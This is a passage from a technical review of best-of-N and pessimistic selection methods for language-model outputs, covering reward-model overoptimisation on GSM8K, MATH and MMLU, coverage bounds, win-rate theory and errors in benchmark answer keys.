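The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini at N = 8,192, with standard errors. The changes are relative, so if the base policy answered 80% of the questions correctly, a change of −5.61% would lower its accuracy to about 75.5%.

| Benchmark and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
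| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.87 ± 0.94 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 5.50 | 7.57 ± 6.05 | 25.41 ± 6.10 | 16.20 ± 6.42 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.71 ± 4.76 | 14.29 ± 5.24 | 24.48 ± 5.55 | 21.12 ± 5.58 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.32 ± 3.98 | 15.36 ± 4.27 | 41.74 ± 4.35 | 21.72 ± 4.19 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.41 ± 3.84 | 18.36 ± 4.02 | 41.47 ± 4.30 | 26.72 ± 3.98 |

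On GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, selecting the top-scoring of 8,192 responses was worse than generating a single response, with a loss of 5.61%, about five standard errors from zero. The pessimistic method avoided this loss, but its gain of 0.87% is indistinguishable from no change. With ArmoRM, best-of-N gained 13.12% and the pessimistic method gained 12.44%.

Of the twelve differences between the two methods, only the 6.5-point gap for OASST on GSM8K is statistically significant, at more than four times its standard error. The next clearest differences, for Gemma-RM on GSM8K and ArmoRM on MATH, are about one standard error. This calculation treats the two errors in each pair as independent. Because both methods answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would probably be more sensitive and might confirm some of the smaller gaps.

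Huang and colleagues give similar tables for three more base policies, which makes 44 comparisons. By the same calculation, the difference exceeds two standard errors in six of them. Five of the six favour the pessimistic method, and all five involve OASST. These are GSM8K with each of the four policies and MATH with Mistral-7B. The sixth, GSM8K with Mistral-7B and ArmoRM, favours best-of-N, which raised accuracy by 63.69%, compared with 53.19% for the pessimistic method. With 44 comparisons, chance should produce about two differences of this size, but the pattern is too regular for chance to explain most of it. Best-of-N's accuracy ended below the base policy's only with OASST.

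The score distributions help explain why ArmoRM was so much safer. For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues separately plotted the scores of all correct and incorrect responses from the policy Gemma-2-2B. The highest ArmoRM score for an incorrect response was below the highest for a correct one. On such a question, best-of-N always selects a correct response when N is large enough, and caution can only lower accuracy. With OASST, the two distributions overlapped much more.

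The table also makes the pessimistic method look somewhat better than it is, because the experimenters tuned β but not N. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly when N is tuned as well, and they suspect that right-or-wrong rewards favour best-of-N. The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow advantage. The pessimistic method prevents a loss of accuracy when the reward model is poor and N is very large, but it has not been shown to reach a higher peak accuracy.

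They also tried a task without an answer key. On 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests to a chat assistant, GPT-4o-mini compared each selected response with responses from the base policy. Cost limited them to five repeats instead of fifty, and the results were too noisy to distinguish between the methods.

### Choosing between the two methods question by question

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) observe in *Best-of-Tails* that the better method depends on how reliable the top scores are, since the pessimistic method makes too little use of reliable scores and best-of-N can select answers that were scored too high by mistake. Their method, also called Best-of-Tails, uses the scores for each question to choose a rule somewhere between the two.

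The method measures how tightly the best scores cluster near the maximum. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the four highest are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. Their distances from the maximum are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The method divides the fourth distance by each of the other three and averages the logarithms, (2.30 + 1.39 + 0.69)/3, to get 1.46. Statisticians call this average, κ, the Hill estimate. In the experiments, the method used roughly the top √N scores, or 32 when N was 1,024.

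A second number, α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), then sets the selection rule. Here κ₀ is the median of κ over all the questions, so a typical question gets α = 1.5. When κ is small, high scores are rare and α is close to 1, so a response's weight grows exponentially with its score, as in a softened form of best-of-N. When κ is large, many responses score near the maximum and α approaches 2, where the weight grows only in proportion to the score, as in the pessimistic method. Hsu and colleagues derive both extremes from a bound on the loss of true reward, but the formula that connects them is a heuristic.

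They tested Best-of-Tails on the same benchmarks with the same four reward models and three of the same base policies. They drew 4,096 responses per question and raised N from 1 to 1,024, with ten trials for each setting. Accuracy under best-of-N generally rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails did better than both on MATH with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM. In other cases it roughly matched the better of the two, which was best-of-N for Llama-3-3B with Llama-RM on MMLU, and the pessimistic method for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-RM on GSM8K.

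Hsu and colleagues added a preference task, AlpacaFarm, with 805 open-ended prompts. They used the gold-model approach, taking as the true reward the score of another reward model, Alpaca-RM, fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human preference data. The best-of-N score again rose and then fell, and the pessimistic method again stopped improving early. An answer key and a gold model fail in different ways, so the similar curves are some evidence that the rise and fall is not just a product of right-or-wrong grading. They do not show that people would have judged the responses the same way.

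### A partial replication

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, wanted to protect people whose private judgements are used to train a reward model. Someone who sees many selected responses could in principle work out whether a particular judgement was in the training data. Adding random noise to the scores before selection limits what such an observer can learn. Noise also makes selection less sensitive to small differences among the top scores, so it might reduce overoptimisation.

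The second study used the protocol of Huang and colleagues with the same four reward models and again Phi-3-Mini, with 10,000 responses per question and N = 4,096. MATH-500 replaced the 512 random MATH questions. The results for ordinary best-of-N, without noise, can therefore be used to check the original ones. The rows below for N = 8,192 come from the first study and those for N = 4,096 from the second.

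| Benchmark and N | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8,192 | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
| GSM8K, 4,096 | −5.18 ± 1.23 | −1.87 ± 1.20 | 7.64 ± 0.82 | 6.47 ± 0.86 |
| MMLU, 8,192 | −5.61 ± 5.50 | 7.57 ± 6.05 | 25.41 ± 6.10 | 16.20 ± 6.42 |
| MMLU, 4,096 | 2.54 ± 2.74 | 5.45 ± 2.94 | −12.74 ± 2.92 | 8.40 ± 4.37 |
| MATH, 8,192 | 3.32 ± 3.98 | 15.36 ± 4.27 | 41.74 ± 4.35 | 21.72 ± 4.19 |
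| MATH, 4,096 | −5.21 ± 1.60 | 2.10 ± 1.79 | 10.80 ± 1.98 | 6.10 ± 1.91 |

Both studies found almost the same fall in accuracy for OASST on GSM8K, which makes it the best-supported result of the protocol. Much of the rest did not replicate. Llama-RM raised accuracy on MMLU by a quarter in one study and lowered it by an eighth in the other, a difference of more than five standard errors. Halving N is unlikely to explain that. The gains on MATH may be smaller in the second study partly because of a higher starting accuracy, since the gains and their standard errors are both percentages of it and both are less than half as large in that study. But a higher starting accuracy cannot turn a large gain into a loss. Differences in the prompt, the version of the policy or the code that reads the answers could have done so. The standard errors reflect only the choice of questions and responses, so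 they understate how much results can vary between laboratories.

The replication gives the pessimistic method more support. By the same calculation as before, the method differs from best-of-N by more than two standard errors in four of twelve comparisons, and it does better in all four. One of these is the MMLU case, where it gained 4.69% and best-of-N lost 12.74% using the same scores. Noise also helped on GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-N gained 0.32% with noisy scores instead of losing 5.18%. With Llama-RM, which works well on GSM8K, noise reduced the gain from 7.64% to 6.90%. Jain and colleagues describe the falls as most pronounced for the two weaker reward models, but the largest fall in their table is for Llama-RM.

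### Best-of-N as an average over score ranks

All these studies use the same four reward models and nearly the same questions, so they provide little evidence of how common the fall is. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined more reward models and identified which part of a reward model's ranking causes the fall.

Rank all the responses that a policy might give to a question by their score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the accuracy of responses at rank u. If the scores have no ties, the expected accuracy of best-of-N is

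V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

A response at rank u is selected if the other N − 1 responses all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N responses could be the one selected, so best-of-N accuracy is an average of accuracy over the ranks, weighted by N·u^(N−1). All ranks have equal weight when N = 1, and the weight shifts towards the top ranks as N grows. Only the order of the scores matters, so any rescaling of the reward model that preserves the order gives the same result.

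In a hypothetical example, the half of responses that a reward model scores lowest have an accuracy of 50%. The other half have an accuracy of 80%, except for the top 0.1% of all responses, which have an accuracy of 30%.

| N | Weight on top 1% | Weight on top 0.1% | Weight on top 0.01% | Best-of-N accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 65.0% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 78.4% |
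| 256 | 92.4% | 22.6% | 2.5% | 68.7% |
| 8,192 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 55.9% | 30.0% |

Accuracy in the example peaks at 79.5% with N = 9. At N = 32 it is about one point lower, so an experiment that stopped there would need more than a few hundred questions to detect the drop. At N = 8,192, selecting with the same reward model gives less than half the accuracy of random choice.

The identity leads to two general results. First, V(N) can fall only if Q(u) falls somewhere, meaning that responses become less accurate over some range of rising scores. Second, no experiment with a limited number of responses can rule out a later fall. For any curve that rises up to some N, another reward model gives a curve that is almost the same up to that point but later drops back to the accuracy of random choice.

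Gui and colleagues also worked out how different kinds of scoring error affect accuracy as N grows. They assumed that the score is the true reward plus an error, with the same error distribution for good and bad responses. If the errors are normally distributed, accuracy keeps improving with N. With a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often, accuracy reaches a plateau. With even heavier tails, extreme scores consist almost entirely of error, and accuracy eventually returns to that of the base policy. Simulations with up to 512 samples agreed, though for the mildest heavy-tailed errors the fall would have come only at a larger N.

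OASST's accuracy on GSM8K fell below the base policy's, which none of these three cases can explain. If the errors have the same distribution for every response, a correct response is at least as likely to win as an incorrect one, so accuracy cannot fall below the base policy's. OASST's errors must therefore have depended on whether the response was correct. Gui and colleagues analyse one such case, in which the errors are larger for worse responses. Best-of-N can then do worse than random choice even when the errors are normally distributed, because the most overrated responses are mostly bad ones.

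### How often accuracy falls

For a broad test, Gui and colleagues used a public collection of graded answers called PPE. It covers five tasks with about 500 prompts each, and has 32 responses to each prompt from one of four base policies. The tasks are MATH, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, a harder version of MMLU, Python programming problems from MBPP+, and IFEval, which tests whether a response follows checkable instructions. Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gives 65 combinations.

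For each pair, they compared the average accuracy of the four top-scoring responses with that of all 32. The top four were less accurate than average in only six pairs, all on the programming task.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | 1 | 0.165 |
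| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | 1 | 0.076 |

A loss of 0.059 means accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Only Eurus-7B showed a clear rise in accuracy followed by a fall. Four of the other reward models lowered accuracy from the second sample onwards. Using a large reward model did not prevent losses, since Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, also lowered accuracy.

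Four of the six reward models have a ranking accuracy below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. They rank programs badly throughout, whereas in the example above the ranking is good overall but the top 0.1% is bad. Ranking accuracy was therefore nearly as useful a warning as the accuracy of the top responses. Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half, used one half to decide whether to limit N, and checked on the other half whether the limit helped. Both measures predicted this very well (0.97 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), and the difference between them was not significant.

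A measure based only on how far the top scores spread out did worse than chance, at 0.36. This gives some reason to doubt Best-of-Tails, which also uses the shape of the scores without knowing which responses are correct, although its Hill estimate is a different statistic. Gui and colleagues could not test Best-of-Tails or the pessimistic method on this collection because it lacks scores on a fixed scale and the base policies' probabilities, which they considered necessary for a fair comparison.

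The wrong programs that the reward models scored highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They more often came with documentation and explanatory prose, but less often included examples or checks. This correlation does not establish that the reward models scored them highly because of their length, documentation or prose.

The researchers also ran a closer test on mathematics. They drew 256 answers to every question in MATH-500 and GSM8K from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored them with four recent reward models, once with the question included and once without. With the question included, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount. On GSM8K, the largest fall consistent with the data was about 1.7 percentage points.

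One of the 16 combinations did show a clear fall. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 0.0597 lower at N = 256, with a 95% interval of 0.0316 to 0.0878. The missing question alone does not explain this result. The fall shrank to 0.0082 when Gui and colleagues put the words "[Question omitted]" where the question would normally be, and to 0.0098 when they put a question from a different problem there. Neither of these falls was significant. In the answer-only format, the answer also took the place of the user's message, a layout the reward model may not have been trained on. The one clear failure on mathematics may therefore be due largely to how the experimenters presented the answers.

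### Why the results differ

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell below the base policy's, while Gui and colleagues found no measurable drop. The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the different results.

The number of samples may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. With N = 256, only 2.5% of the weight falls on the top 0.01% of responses, compared with 56% at N = 8,192, so a fault confined to those responses would have been nearly invisible to Gui and colleagues. But for OASST on GSM8K, Jain and colleagues put the point at which best-of-N falls behind its noisy version well below 100 samples, and a fault that appears so early should have been visible with 256.

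The choice of reward models therefore probably matters more. OASST is small and old, and Gui and colleagues did not include it. ArmoRM did well in both the original study and the PPE collection. It never took best-of-N below the base policy in the original study, and it is not among the six failures in the PPE collection.

Whether a reward model is safe to use can also depend on the base policy, which determines the mistakes the reward model has to score. On the programming task, the four responses Eurus-7B ranked highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, but 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them.

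Finally, the two studies sampled responses differently. Huang and colleagues used temperature 1. For their mathematics test, Gui and colleagues used temperature 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens at each step. The lower temperature and the exclusion both make unusual responses rarer, and a reward model is most likely to make large errors on those responses. This could have prevented some falls in accuracy, but neither study varied the sampling to test this.

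The drops in GSM8K accuracy are thus well established for one weak reward model, but much less so for reward models in general. Scoring the Qwen answers with OASST would take little compute and would separate the effect of the reward model from that of the policy and the sampling.

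## What changes when the true reward is only right or wrong

Findings about selection methods on GSM8K or MATH carry over to advice, summaries and proofs only if they don't depend on right-or-wrong grading. The comparison between best-of-N and the pessimistic method does depend on it, because right-or-wrong grading makes two measures of coverage equal, and best-of-N performs well when they are equal.

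### Two measures of coverage

Coverage concerns how much probability the base policy already gives to the responses a better policy would choose. Call the better policy the target, π*, and the base policy π. For each response, divide its probability under the target by its probability under the base policy. Huang and colleagues summarise these ratios in two ways:

average coverage: C = the mean of π*(y)/π(y) over responses y drawn from the target

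uniform coverage: C∞ = the largest value of π*(y)/π(y) for any response y

Lower numbers mean better coverage. C equals 1 plus the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues use. It cannot exceed C∞, because C is a mean and C∞ is the maximum of the same values.

Uniform coverage can be much larger than average coverage. Suppose the target follows the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular response, to which the base policy assigns a probability of one in a million. The ratio for that response is 0.01/0.000001, so uniform coverage is 10,000. The target gives that response only 1% of the time, so it adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the average. The other responses have a ratio of 0.99 and add about 0.98, so average coverage is about 101.

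### Why right-or-wrong grading makes them equal

Suppose the base policy π answers a question correctly with probability p, and the target policy samples from it until a correct answer appears. The target always earns a true reward of 1. It gives each correct answer y a probability of π(y)/p, which is 1/p times the base policy's probability. This ratio is the same for every correct answer, so its mean and maximum are equal. With p = 0.2, both kinds of coverage are 5.

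No other always-correct target has better coverage of either kind. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to sums over the correct answers gives 1 = (Σπ*)² ≤ (Σπ*²/π) × (Σπ) = C × p, so C is at least 1/p. Since C∞ is at least C, it is also at least 1/p.

Huang and colleagues describe the target slightly differently, as uniform over the correct answers. Taken literally, this means average coverage and uniform coverage can differ. If the base policy gives one correct answer with probability 0.19 and another with probability 0.01, the ratios of target to base probability are 2.6 and 50, so average coverage is 26 and uniform coverage is 50. Their argument still works, because their guarantees hold for any target and the base policy restricted to correct answers is an equally good target.

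With more than two grades, a useful target may favour the best responses more strongly than the merely good ones. Suppose, for example, that a base policy writes proofs that earn 0 marks out of 7 with probability 0.9, 5 marks with probability 0.099 and 7 marks with probability 0.001.

| Target | Mean mark | Average coverage | Uniform coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy restricted to proofs with 5 or 7 marks | 5.02 | 10 | 10 |
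| 90% proofs with 5 marks, 10% with 7 | 5.20 | 18.2 | 100 |
| Only proofs with 7 marks | 7.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The mixed target raises the mean mark and only modestly lowers average coverage, but its uniform coverage is ten times worse. If the grader passed every proof with at least 5 marks and failed the rest, the first two targets would both score 100%, and there would be no reason to prefer the mixed one.

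### What best-of-N can guarantee

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses, and let the loss be the target's expected true reward minus that of the selection method. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove two bounds for best-of-N, where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor":

with average coverage: loss ≲ C × log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

with uniform coverage: loss ≲ exp(−N/C∞) + √(N × ε²)

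The first bound applies once N is at least a constant times C × log(1/ε), and the second applies once N is at least C∞.

In both bounds, the first term reflects the risk of drawing too few good responses. Under right-or-wrong grading, the chance that all N answers are wrong is (1 − p)^N, which is at most exp(−pN). Since C∞ is 1/p, exp(−pN) is the exponential in the second bound. The term √(N × ε²) accounts for the reward model's errors. Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as probable as under the base policy, so the average error on the responses it returns is at most √N times ε.

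The best N balances the two terms. It is about C∞ × log(1/ε) with uniform coverage and about (C/ε)^(2/3) with average coverage. The table shows the resulting guarantees for a reward model with ε = 0.01, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method and type of coverage | Guaranteed loss | Right-or-wrong, p = 0.2 | Target with the one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, average | (C × ε²)^(1/3) | 0.079 | 0.22 |
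| Best-of-N, uniform | √(C∞ × ε²) | 0.022 | 1.0 |
| Pessimistic method, average | √(C × ε²) | 0.022 | 0.10 |

For right-or-wrong grading, best-of-N has the same guarantee as the pessimistic method and needs only about 23 draws. Huang and colleagues also show that no selection method can guarantee a loss below a quarter of √(C × ε²) when C is 16 or more, so the pessimistic method is optimal up to a constant. Best-of-N is not optimal in general, because for every N there is a problem with low average coverage on which it loses roughly ε^(2/3).

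The last column makes the difference look more important than it is. That target differs from the base policy on only 1% of its responses, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the base policy's average reward is already within 0.01 of the target's. All three guarantees are weaker than that. With a more accurate reward model, at ε = 0.0001, the pessimistic method's guarantee would improve to 0.001, while both guarantees for best-of-N would only reach about 0.01. A large gap between the two kinds of coverage therefore matters only if the rare responses are sufficiently valuable and the reward model is sufficiently accurate.

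### Why the benchmarks may hide the difference

Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong rewards favour best-of-N. If so, their benchmarks may have hidden an advantage of the pessimistic method. They suggest that this advantage might appear if graders checked the proof as well as the final answer, a setting in which the researchers expect uniform coverage to be much worse than average coverage.

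Checking proofs would not be enough by itself. If a grader passes a response only when both the answer and the proof are correct, the reward is still 1 or 0. Suppose a quarter of the correct answers in the earlier example have valid proofs, so that p falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Both kinds of coverage then rise from 5 to 20 and remain equal. The test needs marks for quality, such as the 0–7 scale used for competition proofs in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025).

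In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) develop another pessimistic method, and they too use one kind of reward in their theory and another in their experiments. They consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative in practice, because it penalises every departure from the base policy, even where the reward model is unlikely to be wrong. Their own method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score.

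The theorem concerns a graded reward that is a linear function of the response, with the response represented as a list of numbers. Under strong assumptions, the method's advantage over best-of-N grows without limit, at least as fast as √(log N). The experiments used right-or-wrong grading, where the advantage cannot exceed 1, so they could not test that prediction.

The experiments qualify the claim that tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal for right-or-wrong rewards. On GSM8K, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. The new method peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. It could beat the best-of-N peak because the optimality results cover only methods that use just the responses, their scores and their probabilities, and Yu and colleagues also used the reward model's internal features.

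### Win rate instead of expected reward

Adam Block, who co-wrote the original paper, later questioned how much its case against best-of-N matters in practice. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by win rate, the chance that a policy's response beats one from the base policy under the true reward, with a tie counting as half a win. Evaluations of chat assistants commonly report win rate, and it also suits reward models trained on comparisons.

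They also replace squared error with a pairwise error, ε_pw, because multiplying every score by ten changes squared error but not which response best-of-N selects. To compute ε_pw, they draw pairs of responses from the base policy. A pair counts as 1 if the reward model and the true reward put it in opposite orders, ½ if only one of them has a tie, and 0 if they agree.

They measure coverage with E(M), the amount by which the target's probability for a response exceeds M times the base policy's, summed over all responses where it does. For the right-or-wrong target with p = 0.2, E(M) is zero from M = 5 onwards. For the target with the one-in-a-million response, E(M) is below 0.01 for every M from 1 upwards, which is correct because that target differs little from the base policy.

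With these definitions, the win rate that best-of-N loses relative to any target satisfies

loss ≲ N × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + E(N/log(1/ε_pw)).

Sriraman and Block prove that no selection method can guarantee a loss much below the smallest value of M × ε_pw + E(M). Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This also holds for graded rewards. Best-of-N can still overoptimise if N is too large.

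The result also covers win rates against an opponent other than the base policy, as long as the opponent is never more than L times as likely as the base policy to produce any given response. The bound on the loss then grows by up to a factor of L, which can be very large for long responses. For example, an opponent that is 10% more likely than the base policy to choose each of 100 successive words is nearly 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole passage.

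### When win rate and expected reward agree

For right-or-wrong rewards, the choice between win rate and expected reward makes no difference. Let a be a policy's accuracy and p the base policy's. The policy wins when it is right and the base policy is wrong, and ties when both are right or both are wrong, so its win rate is

a(1 − p) + ½[ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)] = ½ + (a − p)/2.

A policy with 30% accuracy has a 55% win rate against one with 20% accuracy. Because win rate rises linearly with accuracy, both measures rank policies in the same order.

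This link does not hold for graded rewards, because win rate does not measure the margin of victory. Suppose the base policy always earns 4 marks out of 7. A policy that always earns 5 has a win rate of 100%. A policy that earns 7 marks 60% of the time and 3 marks otherwise has a higher mean, 5.4, but a win rate of 60%. A method that is optimal for one measure can therefore be a poor choice for the other. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not limit the loss in expected reward when rewards have no upper bound. Multiplying the true reward by 1,000 leaves every comparison unchanged but makes any loss in expected reward 1,000 times larger.

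The win-rate guarantee is also hard to apply to accuracy benchmarks. Two correct answers tie under the true reward, as do two wrong ones, but a reward model that gives every answer a different score always ranks one above the other, which counts as an error of ½. With p = 0.2, a reward model that scores every correct answer above every wrong one still has a pairwise error of ½ × (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.34. It would be perfect for selecting correct answers, yet the bound guarantees almost nothing. Good results on GSM8K therefore do not confirm the win-rate theory, and the theory does not explain them, unless the reward model also scores answers only as right or wrong.

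### When the pessimistic method does worse

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler way to prevent overoptimisation. Their method draws N responses, keeps the top-scoring fraction 1/M and returns one of those at random. A larger N does not weaken its guarantee. They prove that the pessimistic method's loss in win rate can exceed this method's by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best choice of β.

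The proof uses three responses, and the numbers below are one case that meets its conditions. A mediocre response is common, an excellent one is rare, and a worthless one is rarest but gets the highest score. The last three columns show how often each method returns each response, with M = 50 and the best β and N.

| Response | Base probability | Score | True reward | Top-fraction rule | Pessimistic method | Best-of-230 |
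|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.98 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Excellent | 0.0199 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Worthless | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

Compared with always giving the excellent response, the top-fraction rule loses 0.5 percentage points of win rate, the pessimistic method loses 2.0, and tuned best-of-N loses 2.7. The pessimistic method loses about four times as much as the top-fraction rule, but less than best-of-N. The theorem compares the pessimistic method only with the top-fraction rule, so it gives no general reason to prefer best-of-N to the pessimistic method.

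Switching to win rate does not cause the difference either, because the losses in expected reward are almost the same. The pessimistic method does badly because it weights responses by their scores, and the worthless response scores four times as high as the excellent one. If the reward model had scored the excellent response at 0.9, the order would be the same, but the pessimistic method would lose only 0.55 points. It needs the sizes of the scores to be meaningful, whereas the other two methods use only the order of the scores.

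### Whether a numerical reward exists

Sriraman and Block doubt that the sizes of scores mean anything when the only evidence is people's comparisons. If people say only which of two summaries is better, their answers rank the summaries, but many sets of numbers fit the same ranking. The expected reward depends on which set the experimenter picks.

The usual way to estimate the size of a reward gap between two responses is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses how often people prefer one to the other. If they pick the first of two summaries 73% of the time, the gap is 1, and if they pick it 88% of the time, the gap is 2. But this works only if the model's formula is right, and large gaps are very hard to measure. At a gap of 10, people would pick the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, so telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

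Some of the missing information does not matter. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no comparison between them, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes in a proof that it does not change which policy is best. Widening the gap between good and excellent responses does matter, because it changes how much risk is worth taking to get an excellent one.

When answers are graded only right or wrong, there is a single gap in reward between the grades, so their order determines the reward completely, apart from the choice of zero and unit. This makes accuracy convenient for experiments, but those experiments cannot show whether a method would cope with a reward where the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

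### What carries over to graded tasks

Setting a pass mark turns a graded reward between 0 and 1 into a right-or-wrong reward. The expected graded reward equals the chance that the response reaches the pass mark, averaged over all pass marks from 0 to 1. An accuracy experiment measures this chance for only one pass mark.

Some results for right-or-wrong rewards carry over to graded rewards because they hold for every pass mark. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a guarantee for best-of-N with right-or-wrong rewards when it selects by the true reward. The response with the highest true reward reaches every pass mark that any of the N responses reaches, so a similar guarantee holds for graded rewards. Gui and colleagues' formula, which averages accuracy over score ranks, also works with mean reward in place of accuracy. Best-of-N can therefore lower a graded reward only if true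 reward falls as the score rises over some range.

Coverage still matters when the true reward is only right or wrong, including in training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward, whether graded or binary. The bound depends on the error in that reward and on a coverage factor, which can be arbitrarily large if training favours responses that were very rare in the data used to correct the reward.

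The best N for a right-or-wrong reward does not carry over to a graded one. In the example with proofs marked out of 7, 44 draws give a 99% chance of at least one proof with 5 marks or more, but a 99% chance of a proof with 7 marks takes about 4,600 draws. Even with a perfect reward model, an experimenter who set the pass mark at 5 would see almost no benefit beyond 44 draws, although the selected proofs would keep getting better. With an imperfect reward model, accuracy could be falling while the mean mark was still rising.

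Comparisons between methods cannot safely be generalised from right-or-wrong rewards to graded ones either. The theory predicts that best-of-N and the pessimistic method will tie when rewards are right-or-wrong, so a tie on MATH is not evidence that they would tie on essays or advice. A fall in accuracy on GSM8K proves that best-of-N can overoptimise, since a right-or-wrong reward is a special case of a graded one, but it does not show how large the fall would be on other tasks.

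A direct test would compare the two methods on responses marked on a scale, tuning N for one and β for the other. Marking enough responses by hand would be expensive. Experts marked 464 proofs for Ma and colleagues, 16 for each of 29 problems. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using thousands of responses per question.

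## Errors in answer keys, guessing and grading

All these experiments also depend on accurate grading. The answer key may be wrong, the model may have guessed the right answer, and the grading program may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format.

### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. Virology was the worst, with 57 flawed questions, more than half of which had the wrong answer in the key. Other errors came from copying, as in some chemistry questions where part of the question had become option A and the original option D was missing. In one formal logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong.

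Removing the flawed questions also changed the models' ranking. On virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first. Its accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.93, which is far too large a change to be chance. But the new order is mostly noise, because only 43 sound questions remained and a single question separates joint first place (0.93) from fifth (0.91).

In GSM8K, badly written questions are more common than wrong answer keys. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 of its questions to several leading models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They removed 26 questions as contradictory or unclear and corrected one key, which amounts to 9% of the sample, although they give the flawed share as 5% elsewhere in the paper. One removed question starts with ten stalls of cows and later mentions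 twenty. The method misses any flawed question on which all the models' answers match the key.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to search for wrong keys. For each question, they fitted a curve relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the key. Stronger models should match a correct key more often, so Land and Bikel flagged a question if a curve that falls to 0 among the strongest models fitted the answers better than one that rises to 1. They flagged fewer than 1% of questions in multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, and 4% in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The low figure for GSM8K is consistent with the earlier audit, because strong models often still choose the key to an unclear question.

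Land and Bikel flagged many more items in benchmarks that test reward models on pairs of responses. In the worst category, 32% of the items looked wrong, partly because each item pairs a short response, which the key prefers, with a detailed one that contains deliberate errors but is sometimes better anyway. Their results therefore support using mathematics keys rather than preference labels as a stand-in for true reward.

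Disagreement with the key does not prove that the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave another. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked about 1,000 of them and found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Land and Bikel's method was more precise, partly because it takes each model's ability into account. Among its 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, but another language model made that judgement, and it may share the blind spots of the models that disagreed with the key.

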